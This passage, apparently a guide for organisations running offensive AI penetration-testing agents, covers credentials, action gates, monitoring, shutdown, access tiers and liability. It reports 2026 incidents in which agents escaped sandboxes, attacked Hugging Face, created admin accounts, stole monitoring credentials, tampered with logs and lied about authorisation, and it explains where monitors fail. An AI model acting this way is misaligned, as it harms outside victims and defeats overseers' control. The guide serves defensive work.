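Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their design adds complexity and does not solve the problem of false notes in the agent's memory.

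### Credentials limited to one task

An agent's credentials should work only on its target, and only for as long as the task takes. AWS encourages customers to create new accounts for each purpose, with only the permissions the test needs. Customers can give the agent a fixed username and password, or a small program that supplies credentials. The program could issue a new login for every test. AWS says most tests finish within 16 hours, so a login that expires after a day would usually last long enough.

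OpenAI had instead given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. It removed that credential from new workloads after the first takeover, but on July 9 agents got Artifactory to issue them anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Short-lived credentials from the operator do little if the agent can obtain others that last longer, so the operator also has to limit token lifetimes at the service that issues them and cancel every token issued during the test.

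An agent with narrow credentials can miss weaknesses. One with only an ordinary employee's account, for example, won't find a flaw that appears only when a manager approves something. The operator can find such flaws by testing one role at a time, which takes longer but avoids giving one agent every role at once.

If a credential expires in the middle of a task, the agent may report the failed login as a fault in the application or start looking for another way in. Several of the models in Anthropic's tests turned to outside systems after losing or failing at their intended target. The harness should either renew the expired credential or end the task.

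### Blocks on destructive actions

A program can inspect each action before the agent carries it out. ROE Gate's *Your AI Pentest Agent Has No Rules. Until Now* describes a product that does this. The operator writes the rules of engagement in a machine-readable file, and a program separate from the agent checks the target, time and type of every action. The operator can forbid whole categories, such as direct database access or attacks meant to overload a server. If an action passes, the program issues a signed approval that works once and expires after 30 seconds. The tool that performs the action won't run without this approval.

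This check needs a network limit behind it, because a hijacker who controls the worker may be able to bypass the check, as with the guardrails that Pasquini and colleagues tested. ROE Gate claims that no action can bypass it, which is plausible for a well-behaved agent that uses only the tools it has.

ROE Gate sends unclear cases to a second model, which the product's page describes as immune to prompt injection from the agent. The second model sees only the proposed action and the rules, which should help, but "immune" is too strong because the agent still writes the details of the action. The page has no results from tests against a hijacked agent.

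Blocking commands is also of limited use. Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in stopping an agent from deleting files on its own worker, which the operator will destroy anyway. The more important harm is to the target, where a harmless-looking request can have a large effect. AWS limits how many requests its agent can make to a target, but warns that the agent may still affect the application's business operations in unintended ways.

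A more dependable limit is an account that can read data but not change it, because the database then rejects a deletion no matter what the agent intended. However, penetration testers look for ways around this kind of restriction, and an agent may find one, so the operator still needs a recent backup.

All these blocks leave some findings unconfirmed. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to change data can't prove that one employee can alter another's bank details. The operator could allow that test on a replica with invented employees.

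### Human approval

The operator can require a person's approval for steps that a fixed rule can't judge. Rapid7 classifies each proposed test of a running system as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous, and a person must approve the last two kinds. For now, one of its testers approves the non-destructive tests too.

Rapid7's design could later let low-risk, read-only actions run without approval. Sorting actions by risk would matter much more then, because a test wrongly labeled non-destructive would run without anyone seeing it first. Rapid7 reports exceptional results from the system but gives no figures for how often the sorting is wrong or how many proposals its testers reject.

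AWS's customers have less control before the agent acts. They can exclude web addresses and choose which kinds of weakness to look for, but they can't preview the agent's plan because the agent develops it while exploring. AWS suggests that customers watch the logs and stop the test if they don't like its direction.

Approving an agent's actions takes a skilled person's time, and the reviews get worse as the agent gets faster. If an agent proposes 60 tests an hour, the reviewer has one minute for each and may soon approve them out of habit.

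Another model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the review would also have flagged. Flagging most dangerous actions may also not be enough, since a single unflagged action can let the agent escape.

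Approvals have to arrive through a channel that agents can't write to. Otherwise, one agent may mistake another's message for permission, as happened at OpenAI. A signed approval like ROE Gate's would address this, as long as the agents can't access the signing key.

### Passwords in reports

An agent should not copy passwords it finds into its report, which AWS's agent did when Fan tested it. ROE Gate lets the operator require that the log record the discovery of a credential but omit the credential itself. A program can also search finished reports for passwords and keys and remove them.

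The developer can usually use the account and file names to identify which password leaked, but a key that appears in ten places may be harder to trace.

Programs that remove secrets can miss some of them. They recognize common formats, such as the keys of large cloud companies, more easily than passwords that look like ordinary words. Secrets may also remain in screenshots or raw tool output. In the design by Pasquini and colleagues, all files from the worker pass through one channel, which is a convenient place to remove secrets before they are copied elsewhere.

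### How much a second barrier adds

OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal and stresses that they should be independent. A calculation with invented percentages shows why independence matters.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to reach something outside its scope, and a barrier stops 95% of such attempts. On average, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 attempts get through. If a second barrier also stops 95%, independently of the first, the average falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025.

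If both barriers depend on the same service, which fails 2% of the time, and neither stops anything when the service fails, the average becomes 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.025, or about 0.22. This is roughly nine times the average with independent barriers.

| Barriers, each stopping 95% | Attempts that get through, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One | 0.5 |
| Two, independent | 0.025 |
| Two, sharing a service that fails 2% of the time | 0.22 |
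| Three, sharing a service that fails 2% of the time | 0.20 |
| Two, sharing a service that fails 1% of the time | 0.12 |

When two barriers depend on the same service, adding a third that also depends on it hardly helps, while halving the service's failure rate nearly halves the number of attempts that get through. An operator with two barriers should therefore check what they have in common before adding a third. For example, a firewall and a proxy may read their permitted addresses from the same file, so one wrong entry opens both. Both may also let the agent use the same package service, such as OpenAI's Artifactory. A flaw in that service would then let the agent past both, however well they otherwise worked.

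The calculation is probably too optimistic about persistent agents. It treats each attempt as independent, but an agent that finds a gap can use it again and tell other agents about it, as OpenAI's agents did. After that, the share of attempts a barrier stopped in the past is a poor predictor of the share it will stop.

### Realistic tests and wider access

Tight limits make a test less like a real attack. After its incidents, Irregular argued that models need internet access for a full test of their cyber capabilities (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). AISI had opened its test to the internet because a capable human attacker would have access too. An operator could likewise object that an agent confined to two servers and a test account will miss the attacks that criminals would use.

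The objection is stronger for evaluators than for operators, because any limit may lower the score an evaluator is trying to measure. An operator can still find many weaknesses to repair when the agent is tightly limited.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the institute's research platform that contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

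AISI used models in three ways:

- a coding agent reviewed the source code
- an autonomous agent attacked the copy
- a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran

The second and third methods both found a serious misconfiguration that AISI had not known about. Exploiting it required combining five steps, and one model found the whole route for less than £150. The misconfiguration also affected the production platform, so AISI was able to fix it there without having attacked that platform. In this case, neither using a copy nor requiring approval for every action prevented an important finding.

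The source code review had the least access and was the easiest to start, but it took the most staff time because it produced the most reports of serious flaws, and experienced engineers had to work out which were real. Tighter limits can therefore shift work from supervising the agent to checking its results.

This was only one exercise, and AISI can't know what its agents missed by working on a copy instead of the production system. The copy was also unusually good, with the same defenses as the original. An operator with an older or less complete copy will probably miss more.

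Operators can recover some of the missing realism by widening the agent's access in steps. Rapid7 would allow more autonomy in its internal labs than in tests for clients. An operator might begin on a replica with a person approving every action, then let read-only actions run unattended, and then move to a few production servers with approval required again. Relaxing one limit at a time is best because the operator then knows which change to reverse if the agent starts to misbehave.

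The operator also has to decide how many runs without a problem an agent must complete before the next step. A rule from statistics is that after *n* independent runs without a problem, the true rate of problems could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so 30 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. In AISI's incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, and an agent with that rate would complete 30 clean runs about one time in 13.

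A run should count as clean only if the agent never tried to leave its scope, so even an attempt that a barrier blocked should disqualify the run. Otherwise the record would show only that the barriers worked, which is little reason to remove one. The count of clean runs should restart when the operator changes the model or the harness.

Some limits should stay in place however well the agent behaves. For example, a supplier's servers have to stay off the list of allowed targets until the supplier agrees to a test, even if the agent has a long record of clean runs.

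## How is a running agent watched and stopped?

An operator has to compare what an agent does with what its rules permit. To stop the agent, the operator has to end its process and take away everything it has gained. Technical limits reduce the need to watch and stop agents but don't eliminate it, because agents at OpenAI got past limits the company trusted. In most of the public incidents of 2026, the operator took days or months to notice a problem.

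### Alarms that are usually the test

Security software raises an alert when someone scans a network, guesses passwords or uses a known attack tool. An authorized agent does all of these as part of its job. Suppose an agent sets off 200 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours a day. If real intruders cause one alert a month, the analyst will see about 6,000 alerts from the agent for every one from an intruder, and will probably stop checking carefully long before the intruder's alert appears.

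The operator could tell the security software to ignore the agent's machine, but that would also hide overreach by the agent and attacks by anyone who hijacks it.

Human red teams have the same problem on a smaller scale. They handle it through deconfliction, which lets defenders find out whether suspicious activity belongs to the test. A few people inside the organization know about the exercise, and one of them checks the time, source and target of the activity against the red team's notes before the defenders do something drastic, such as disconnecting a server or calling the police. In the European tests of banks, the control team can make this check.

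Red teams can also mark their traffic, for example by using agreed network addresses or adding a label to web requests, which makes it faster to check whether activity belongs to the exercise. But if the defenders know the mark, the exercise no longer tests whether they would notice a real attack, so the red team may share it only with the informed insiders. An intruder who learns the mark can also copy it.

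### What an agent needs in addition

Defenders can phone a human tester to ask whether an attack was part of the test, but an agent's answer is much less reliable. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to be authorized while attacking a real company, and Mythos 5 denied that its code contained malware. Defenders therefore have to use records that the agent doesn't control to distinguish its activity from a real attack (deconfliction).

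Those records are useful only if the agent has accounts, keys and a network address that no person or other program uses. If many agents share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, the credential can't show which agent took an action.

The harness should send its records to a separate system as it writes them, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the scorer. The monitoring tools need protection too, since agents stole credentials for OpenAI's sensors on July 19.

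The agent also needs an owner who knows the rules of engagement, is on call at all hours and can stop the run without asking anyone else.

Software can then do much of the checking by comparing the network's records with the harness's.

| What the records show | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The activity did not come from the agent's machine or accounts. | A real intruder | Treat it as an attack, and pause the agent so its traffic doesn't hide the intruder's. |
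| The harness sent the command, and the target is permitted. | The test | Let it continue. |
| The harness sent the command, but the target is not permitted. | Overreach, or hijacking through something the agent read | Stop the run. |
| The activity came from the agent's machine or accounts, but the harness sent no matching command. | Hijacking or a stolen key | Isolate the machine and cancel the agent's credentials. |

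OpenAI's alert of June 27 belongs in the third row, because the scan came from a test but went beyond the test's targets. The fourth row covers the hijackers that Pasquini and colleagues found would be invisible from the orchestrator. One command can start a tool that makes thousands of requests, so the comparison won't be exact. It would also miss a hijacker who uses the agent only against permitted targets, because that activity would look like the test.

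### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | First out-of-scope act | First alert | Containment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: takeover of Artifactory | June 26 | June 27 | July 5, but agents were online again by July 8 | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 8 | By July 16 at Hugging Face; July 19 at OpenAI | July 19–20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
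| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | July 28, within about an hour | AISI's security team |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | April, for the earliest | None reported during the runs | July 23, when Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations | Anthropic, by reviewing transcripts |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | None reported during the run | The run ended when the model used up its budget | Anthropic, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR |

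The dates for OpenAI depend on which event is treated as the start. The table starts with the takeover of Artifactory and then with the agents' return to the internet, but OpenAI dates the first unexpected file in Artifactory to April 20.

AISI responded fastest. On the morning of July 28, its security team saw data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity, and it found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs.

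AISI's agents had been acting out of scope for about three days before the first alert, and the response then took about an hour. Earlier detection could therefore have saved far more time than a faster response. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers. AISI had no monitor that compared the agents' actions with their task.

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the agent's operator does, but they may not know whom to contact. A diagram that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report shows that someone on GitHub publicly warned about the malware during the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent was using invented identities, so this person presumably did not know that AISI was running it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. An operator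 could shorten such delays by sending the agent's traffic from addresses that outsiders can look up and trace to the test's owner.

An operator also cannot count on its victims to notice. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts, the saved records of what a model wrote and did during a run. The first search began on July 23 with about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents.

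Anthropic had used AI agents for that search to get results quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have internet access. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident. Limiting the search to runs Anthropic thought were connected was risky, because it had already been wrong about which environments were connected.

The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Its first stage checked the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

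The search found all four known cases, which is a useful but limited check. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16 (0.5<sup>4</sup>). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

An operator with only a few agents can probably review every transcript instead of guessing which ones matter. It has to keep transcripts long enough to review incidents that are discovered late, since Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened. It should also protect old transcripts as carefully as it protects the agent's reports.

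### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents. A new classifier, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle new behavior.

The filters on released models would have stopped all three incidents at the instruction stage. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, the filters still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. They would probably also flag much of the authorized work in a penetration test.

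Claude Code has another check, which reviews each proposed action for harm that the user probably doesn't want. It would have blocked more than half of the actions in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 transcripts, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the low rate may be partly because it had configured the check to allow the normal activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. An operator's monitor also has to permit hacking, so it needs the list of permitted targets to tell authorized attacks from unauthorized ones.

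Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught two of the three incidents. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But the reasoning exposed the internal research model, which wrote about the harm it had caused. A monitor should therefore check actions both alone and together with the reasoning.

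### Thirty minutes to notify, thirty to decide

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

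Even if both steps had taken the full half hour, the new rules would have required a pause by 13:03 on July 19, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

The rules might not have helped on June 27, because responders could have seen that the alarm came from a test and dismissed it as false. An operator should count an alarm as false only if the activity stayed in scope. The first 30 minutes also start only when a monitor finds something, so at AISI they would not have started for about three days.

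At the speed CrowdStrike reported for ARTEX, an agent could run 750 commands in the half hour that people take to decide. Anthropic's new classifier therefore blocks the action before it runs and ends the task, then alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly asks outside evaluators to give a monitor the scope of the exercise and have it watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions.

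Stopping first means a false alarm can end a test that has run for days. A pause is less disruptive because the owner can let the agent continue. But a pause can leave work half finished, for example with a session still open or a setting changed, so somebody should check the target before the agent resumes.

The rules also have to cover what happens when nobody responds. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't answer within a short time. A firm that tests its payroll system at night needs an automatic shutoff at least as much.

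### The cost of continuous monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered detection system. Activation probes first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text. Possible problems then go to a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond at the end. The early checks must use little enough compute to run constantly, and the slower ones handle only what the early checks flag.

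OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models. If the same proportion applied to the version of ARTEMIS that cost $59 an hour, monitoring would add about $12 an hour, or $2,000 for a week of continuous testing. That is far less than it would cost to have people watch around the clock, but the operator still needs someone to answer the alerts.

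An operator that rents a model normally can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it has to start with a reviewing model or fixed rules about targets. The operator's share could therefore be higher or lower than OpenAI's 20%.

### Finding and stopping every copy

An operator can only stop the agents it knows are running. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version that was still in light use.

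OpenAI has since been building tools that let responders find and stop evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. In November 2026, it announced Control Room on its *Safety* news page as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

An organization with one agent can manage with a list of each test's machines, sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The kill switch should stop everything on that list and prevent new copies from starting. The operator should try the switch before the test, while the agent is doing something harmless.

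Programs that an agent starts on other people's machines may keep running after the agent is stopped. OpenAI's agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would not have removed that program.

### Removing what the agent leaves behind

The operator should save evidence before cleaning up. On July 5, OpenAI took Artifactory offline but preserved its storage. It later kept copies of files that agents had left in another company's storage service, and found the Hugging Face credentials among them. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to connect the two incidents. An operator that normally destroys the agent's worker after each test should copy it first if anything went wrong.

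Next, the operator has to cancel the credentials it gave the agent, those the agent found and those the agent created. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The operator should first replace the key that signs login tokens, because an agent that still has it can regain administrator access.

OpenAI's responders also shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for the message board. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had taken over and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Rebuilding is slow, but after an agent has had administrator access, it is safer than trying to find every change the agent made.

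Most penetration tests will leave much less behind. In the payroll example, the firm might have to close two test accounts, cancel their sessions and delete a few uploaded files. The harness can list these as the agent creates them. The firm should also compare the servers with a copy made before the test, because a hijacker's changes won't be on that list.

Before restarting an agent, the operator should know which failure it has repaired and who may approve the restart. OpenAI now plans to define who can decide to pause, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restore service. It also reviews each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

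### Telling the people affected

Some harm remains after the operator cleans its own systems, and only the people affected can repair it. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account and downloaded chat histories. Anthropic could stop the evaluation, but it couldn't itself restore the account or warn the company's users.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organizations on July 27, four days after it started its review. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the day it found the stolen credentials.

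A useful notice states when the agent was active, which systems and records it reached, what it changed and which credentials it saw. The operator needs complete logs to provide this, and it should collect its suppliers' security contacts before the test. The operator should send the notice without waiting to understand everything, because a stolen password keeps working until its owner replaces it.

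## Who may run the agent, and who answers for it?

Only a small group of named people should run the agent, and none of them should be able to both choose its targets and launch it. If the agent harms an outsider, the outsider will usually seek compensation first from the organization running it. Whether the organization can recover that money from the company that supplied the agent or the model depends mostly on contracts.

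### An insider-risk program for people and software

Organizations that manage insider risk already have most of the measures they need for an offensive agent, though some suit software better than others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* recommends separating duties, limiting access, watching for warning signs from the hiring process onward, and following a set procedure when someone leaves.

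| Measure | For the people who command the agent | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person answers for each test. | A register lists the agent's owner, model version and accounts. |
| Separation of duties | One person sets the scope and another launches the test. | The agent can't change its scope or permissions. |
| Vetting | Background checks before access, and again after a move to a riskier job | Trials on simulated targets, and again after a change of model or harness |
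| Access review | The owner regularly confirms who still needs access. | The owner removes any permission the next test doesn't need. |
| End of a project | Staff lose access to the agent and its findings. | The operator cancels its accounts and destroys its working environment. |
| Support and discipline | Managers respond to grievances, money trouble and broken rules. | No equivalent |

In the payroll example, the head of security could approve the two web servers, and a tester could start the run but not edit the list of servers. An engineer who wanted to use the agent to look up colleagues' salaries would then need a second person's help. This doesn't work if one administrator controls both accounts, or if two people conspire. A firm with only one security specialist can ask a manager from another department to approve the scope.

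The research firm Forrester says companies should name an incident owner, set conditions for stopping, and have a procedure for notifying outsiders before any test of a highly capable model. An incident owner with the rules of engagement at hand might have asked why a test was scanning the research network at OpenAI on June 27.

CMS's *Personnel Security (PS)*, the policy of the US agency that runs Medicare, requires screening before staff get access, at intervals afterwards, and whenever they move to a higher-risk position. A job that involves launching an offensive agent would reasonably count as one. Screening has limits, though. Peter Williams was a trusted general manager when he stole his employer's exploits. Screening an agent is even less reliable because some models can detect when they are being tested.

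Other measures work better on software than on people. An operator can record everything an agent does and read its reasoning. Monitoring employees this closely would be intrusive and often illegal. The operator can also cut off an agent completely. AISI disabled all users' access to the models on the day it discovered its incident, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. A contractor who leaves, by contrast, still remembers the weaknesses they knew about, such as a server's weak password, so the operator should repair those first.

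### Nadella's argument

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues for treating all advanced models as insider risks. Engineers can trace what ordinary software does to particular lines of code, but nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or settings. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella argues that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for those actions.

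Nadella says that a powerful model with access to important systems may make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. A company should therefore keep its controls outside the model and assume from the start that the model is compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

Nadella also wants companies to:

- avoid depending on one model for an important outcome, or letting it check its own work
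- keep tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action
- test the whole system continuously, including how it fails
- tell affected people promptly when something goes wrong, and share the lessons with the industry

Nadella supports using models to check one another, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model checking another. That is a fair criticism of products that use a second model to approve an agent's actions. Using such a model alongside a fixed network limit is safer than using it instead of one.

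The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that this approach leaves the cost and liability with buyers, while Microsoft sells them the AI. This is a good objection about who should pay, but it doesn't weaken the technical argument, because only the buyer can decide what an agent may reach on the buyer's network.

The comparison with employees may also be too mild, because companies usually trust most of their staff and look for the exceptions, whereas Nadella would have them distrust every model from the start. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, draws a more useful lesson from employment, that ability and authority are separate questions. A brilliant analyst doesn't automatically get authority to sign for the company's money. Neely complains that most companies answer both questions with a single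 click when they deploy AI. A high score on a hacking test is a reason to consider using an offensive agent, but it is little help in deciding which systems the agent should be allowed to attack.

### Who gets a model with fewer safeguards

An operator may also need permission from the model's developer, because the safeguards on released models block much of the work of a penetration test. OpenAI lifts some of these safeguards for vetted customers through Daybreak, and Anthropic does so through its Cyber Verification Program.

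| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits | Organizations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking weaknesses | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits | Organizations, with up to 75 approved users |
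| Anthropic, Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 approved users |

The difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced attack requests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for this work and available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses requests such as penetration tests of production systems. An operator who wants such a test from OpenAI's models will probably need Red.

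Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what an in-house team needs for Red Team Access. The organization must show that it has a real security program, such as through a recognized certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

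The applicant must also attest to background checks, organization-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. These measures largely match those in an insider-risk program, so a company that has one will find it easier to apply. However, Anthropic relies on the company's own statement for several of these measures.

Some organizations can't get access, however good their controls are. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic says it considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or compel an organization to hand over access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

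When a company hires outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm, not the company, to apply for access and to get separate approval for client work. The firm's staff must operate the model and give the client only finished work. OpenAI likewise bars customers from extending Daybreak to third parties, and directs companies with outward-facing services to a partner program.

Approval can end quickly. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. An operator should find out what its agent does if the model stops responding during a test.

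### What the developer keeps

Anthropic normally requires customers in the program to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos models for 30 days, and longer if automated systems flag them. By default, no Anthropic staff can read them. If a flag leads to human review, only a small group of approved reviewers can see the content, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

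Anthropic wants to compare many requests because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. But an offensive agent's prompts and outputs also contain its operator's weaknesses, so the developer holds another copy of information a thief would want. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic relaxed its retention requirement for some customers after companies objected. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

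The developer's records don't replace the operator's own. Anthropic discovered its January incident seven months later, long after a 30-day record would have expired.

### Should more defenders have access?

Defenders need less-restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates, and that Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyze the attack on it. Attackers have fewer such problems, since they can download models and tools like ARTEX. OpenAI argues that defenders have little time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. In its announcement, it quotes a customer at the security firm SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks. Because OpenAI published this praise itself, it is weak evidence of how the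 model performs for others.

The argument against wider access is that each approved customer is another possible source of misuse. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse. It also says that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment, which vetting customers doesn't address.

An organization that passes vetting can still employ dishonest people. If 1,000 organizations each filled their 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team tier, 75,000 people would have access. Even if only one in 10,000 were dishonest, seven or eight dishonest people would have access. An outsider could also steal an honest user's account. To reduce the risk of account theft, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for the tier, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key.

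The case for wider access is strongest for work that rarely requires attacking a live system, such as incident response, code review and malware analysis. It is weaker for penetration testing, where a mistake or a dishonest user can do more harm. The tiers broadly reflect this difference.

In August, OpenAI called for continuous testing of production systems. That is hard to reconcile with its post introducing the two Daybreak tiers that month, which advises approved customers to run security work in controlled environments without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet.

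### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider

Suppose the payroll agent breaks into the login supplier's servers, and the supplier spends $400,000 on repairs. The supplier could seek the money from the firm that ran the agent, the vendor that sold it, or the developer of the model it runs on. An insurer might pay part of the bill.

The law is clearest that the agent itself can't be held responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that an airline's chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares. California's AB 316 is broader. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

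The operator faces the greatest legal risk, because it chose the target and gave the agent its access. But to win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is what many break-ins cause. The supplier has a stronger claim if its contract with the operator covers the damage. A stranger whose server the agent attacked would have no such contract.

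Contracts also largely determine what the operator can recover from others. Many software vendors limit their liability to the fees the customer paid. If a vendor with such a limit charged $1,200 for the test, the firm could recover at most $1,200 of the $400,000 from it, even if the vendor's address check had failed.

The developer's terms may even require the operator to cover the developer's costs. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access to cyber models, the customer is responsible for all activity on its approved accounts. If a third party makes a claim because someone used those accounts in violation of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, although there is an exception for government bodies that can't legally agree to this.

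The terms do not permit uses that may cause harm or unauthorized access. Read literally, this could make the customer pay when the agent does something the customer had forbidden, even if the model's training contributed. A court might read the terms more narrowly, but an operator should settle the point before signing.

The operator's insurance may not cover harm its agent causes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. A cyber policy might cover an attack on the policyholder but not one by the policyholder's own agent. The operator should ask its insurer for a written answer about coverage that names the agent and the kind of test.

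It is unclear whether, under American computer crime law, a firm "intentionally" enters a computer when its agent does so against instructions. It is also unclear how a court would divide the blame between an operator with weak network limits and a developer whose model violated a clear prohibition. An outsider who hijacked the agent would also be at fault, but the victim might never find them.

A new European Union directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. But it covers people, not companies, so it wouldn't help the supplier in this example.

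### Legal action over the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face has led to investigations and lawsuits, but there appears to be no judgment yet. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including the agent's notes to itself about escaping its controls. Operators should therefore expect that their agents' notes and transcripts could become evidence.

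In September, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court to hold it liable for the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the same month and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe of several AI developers.

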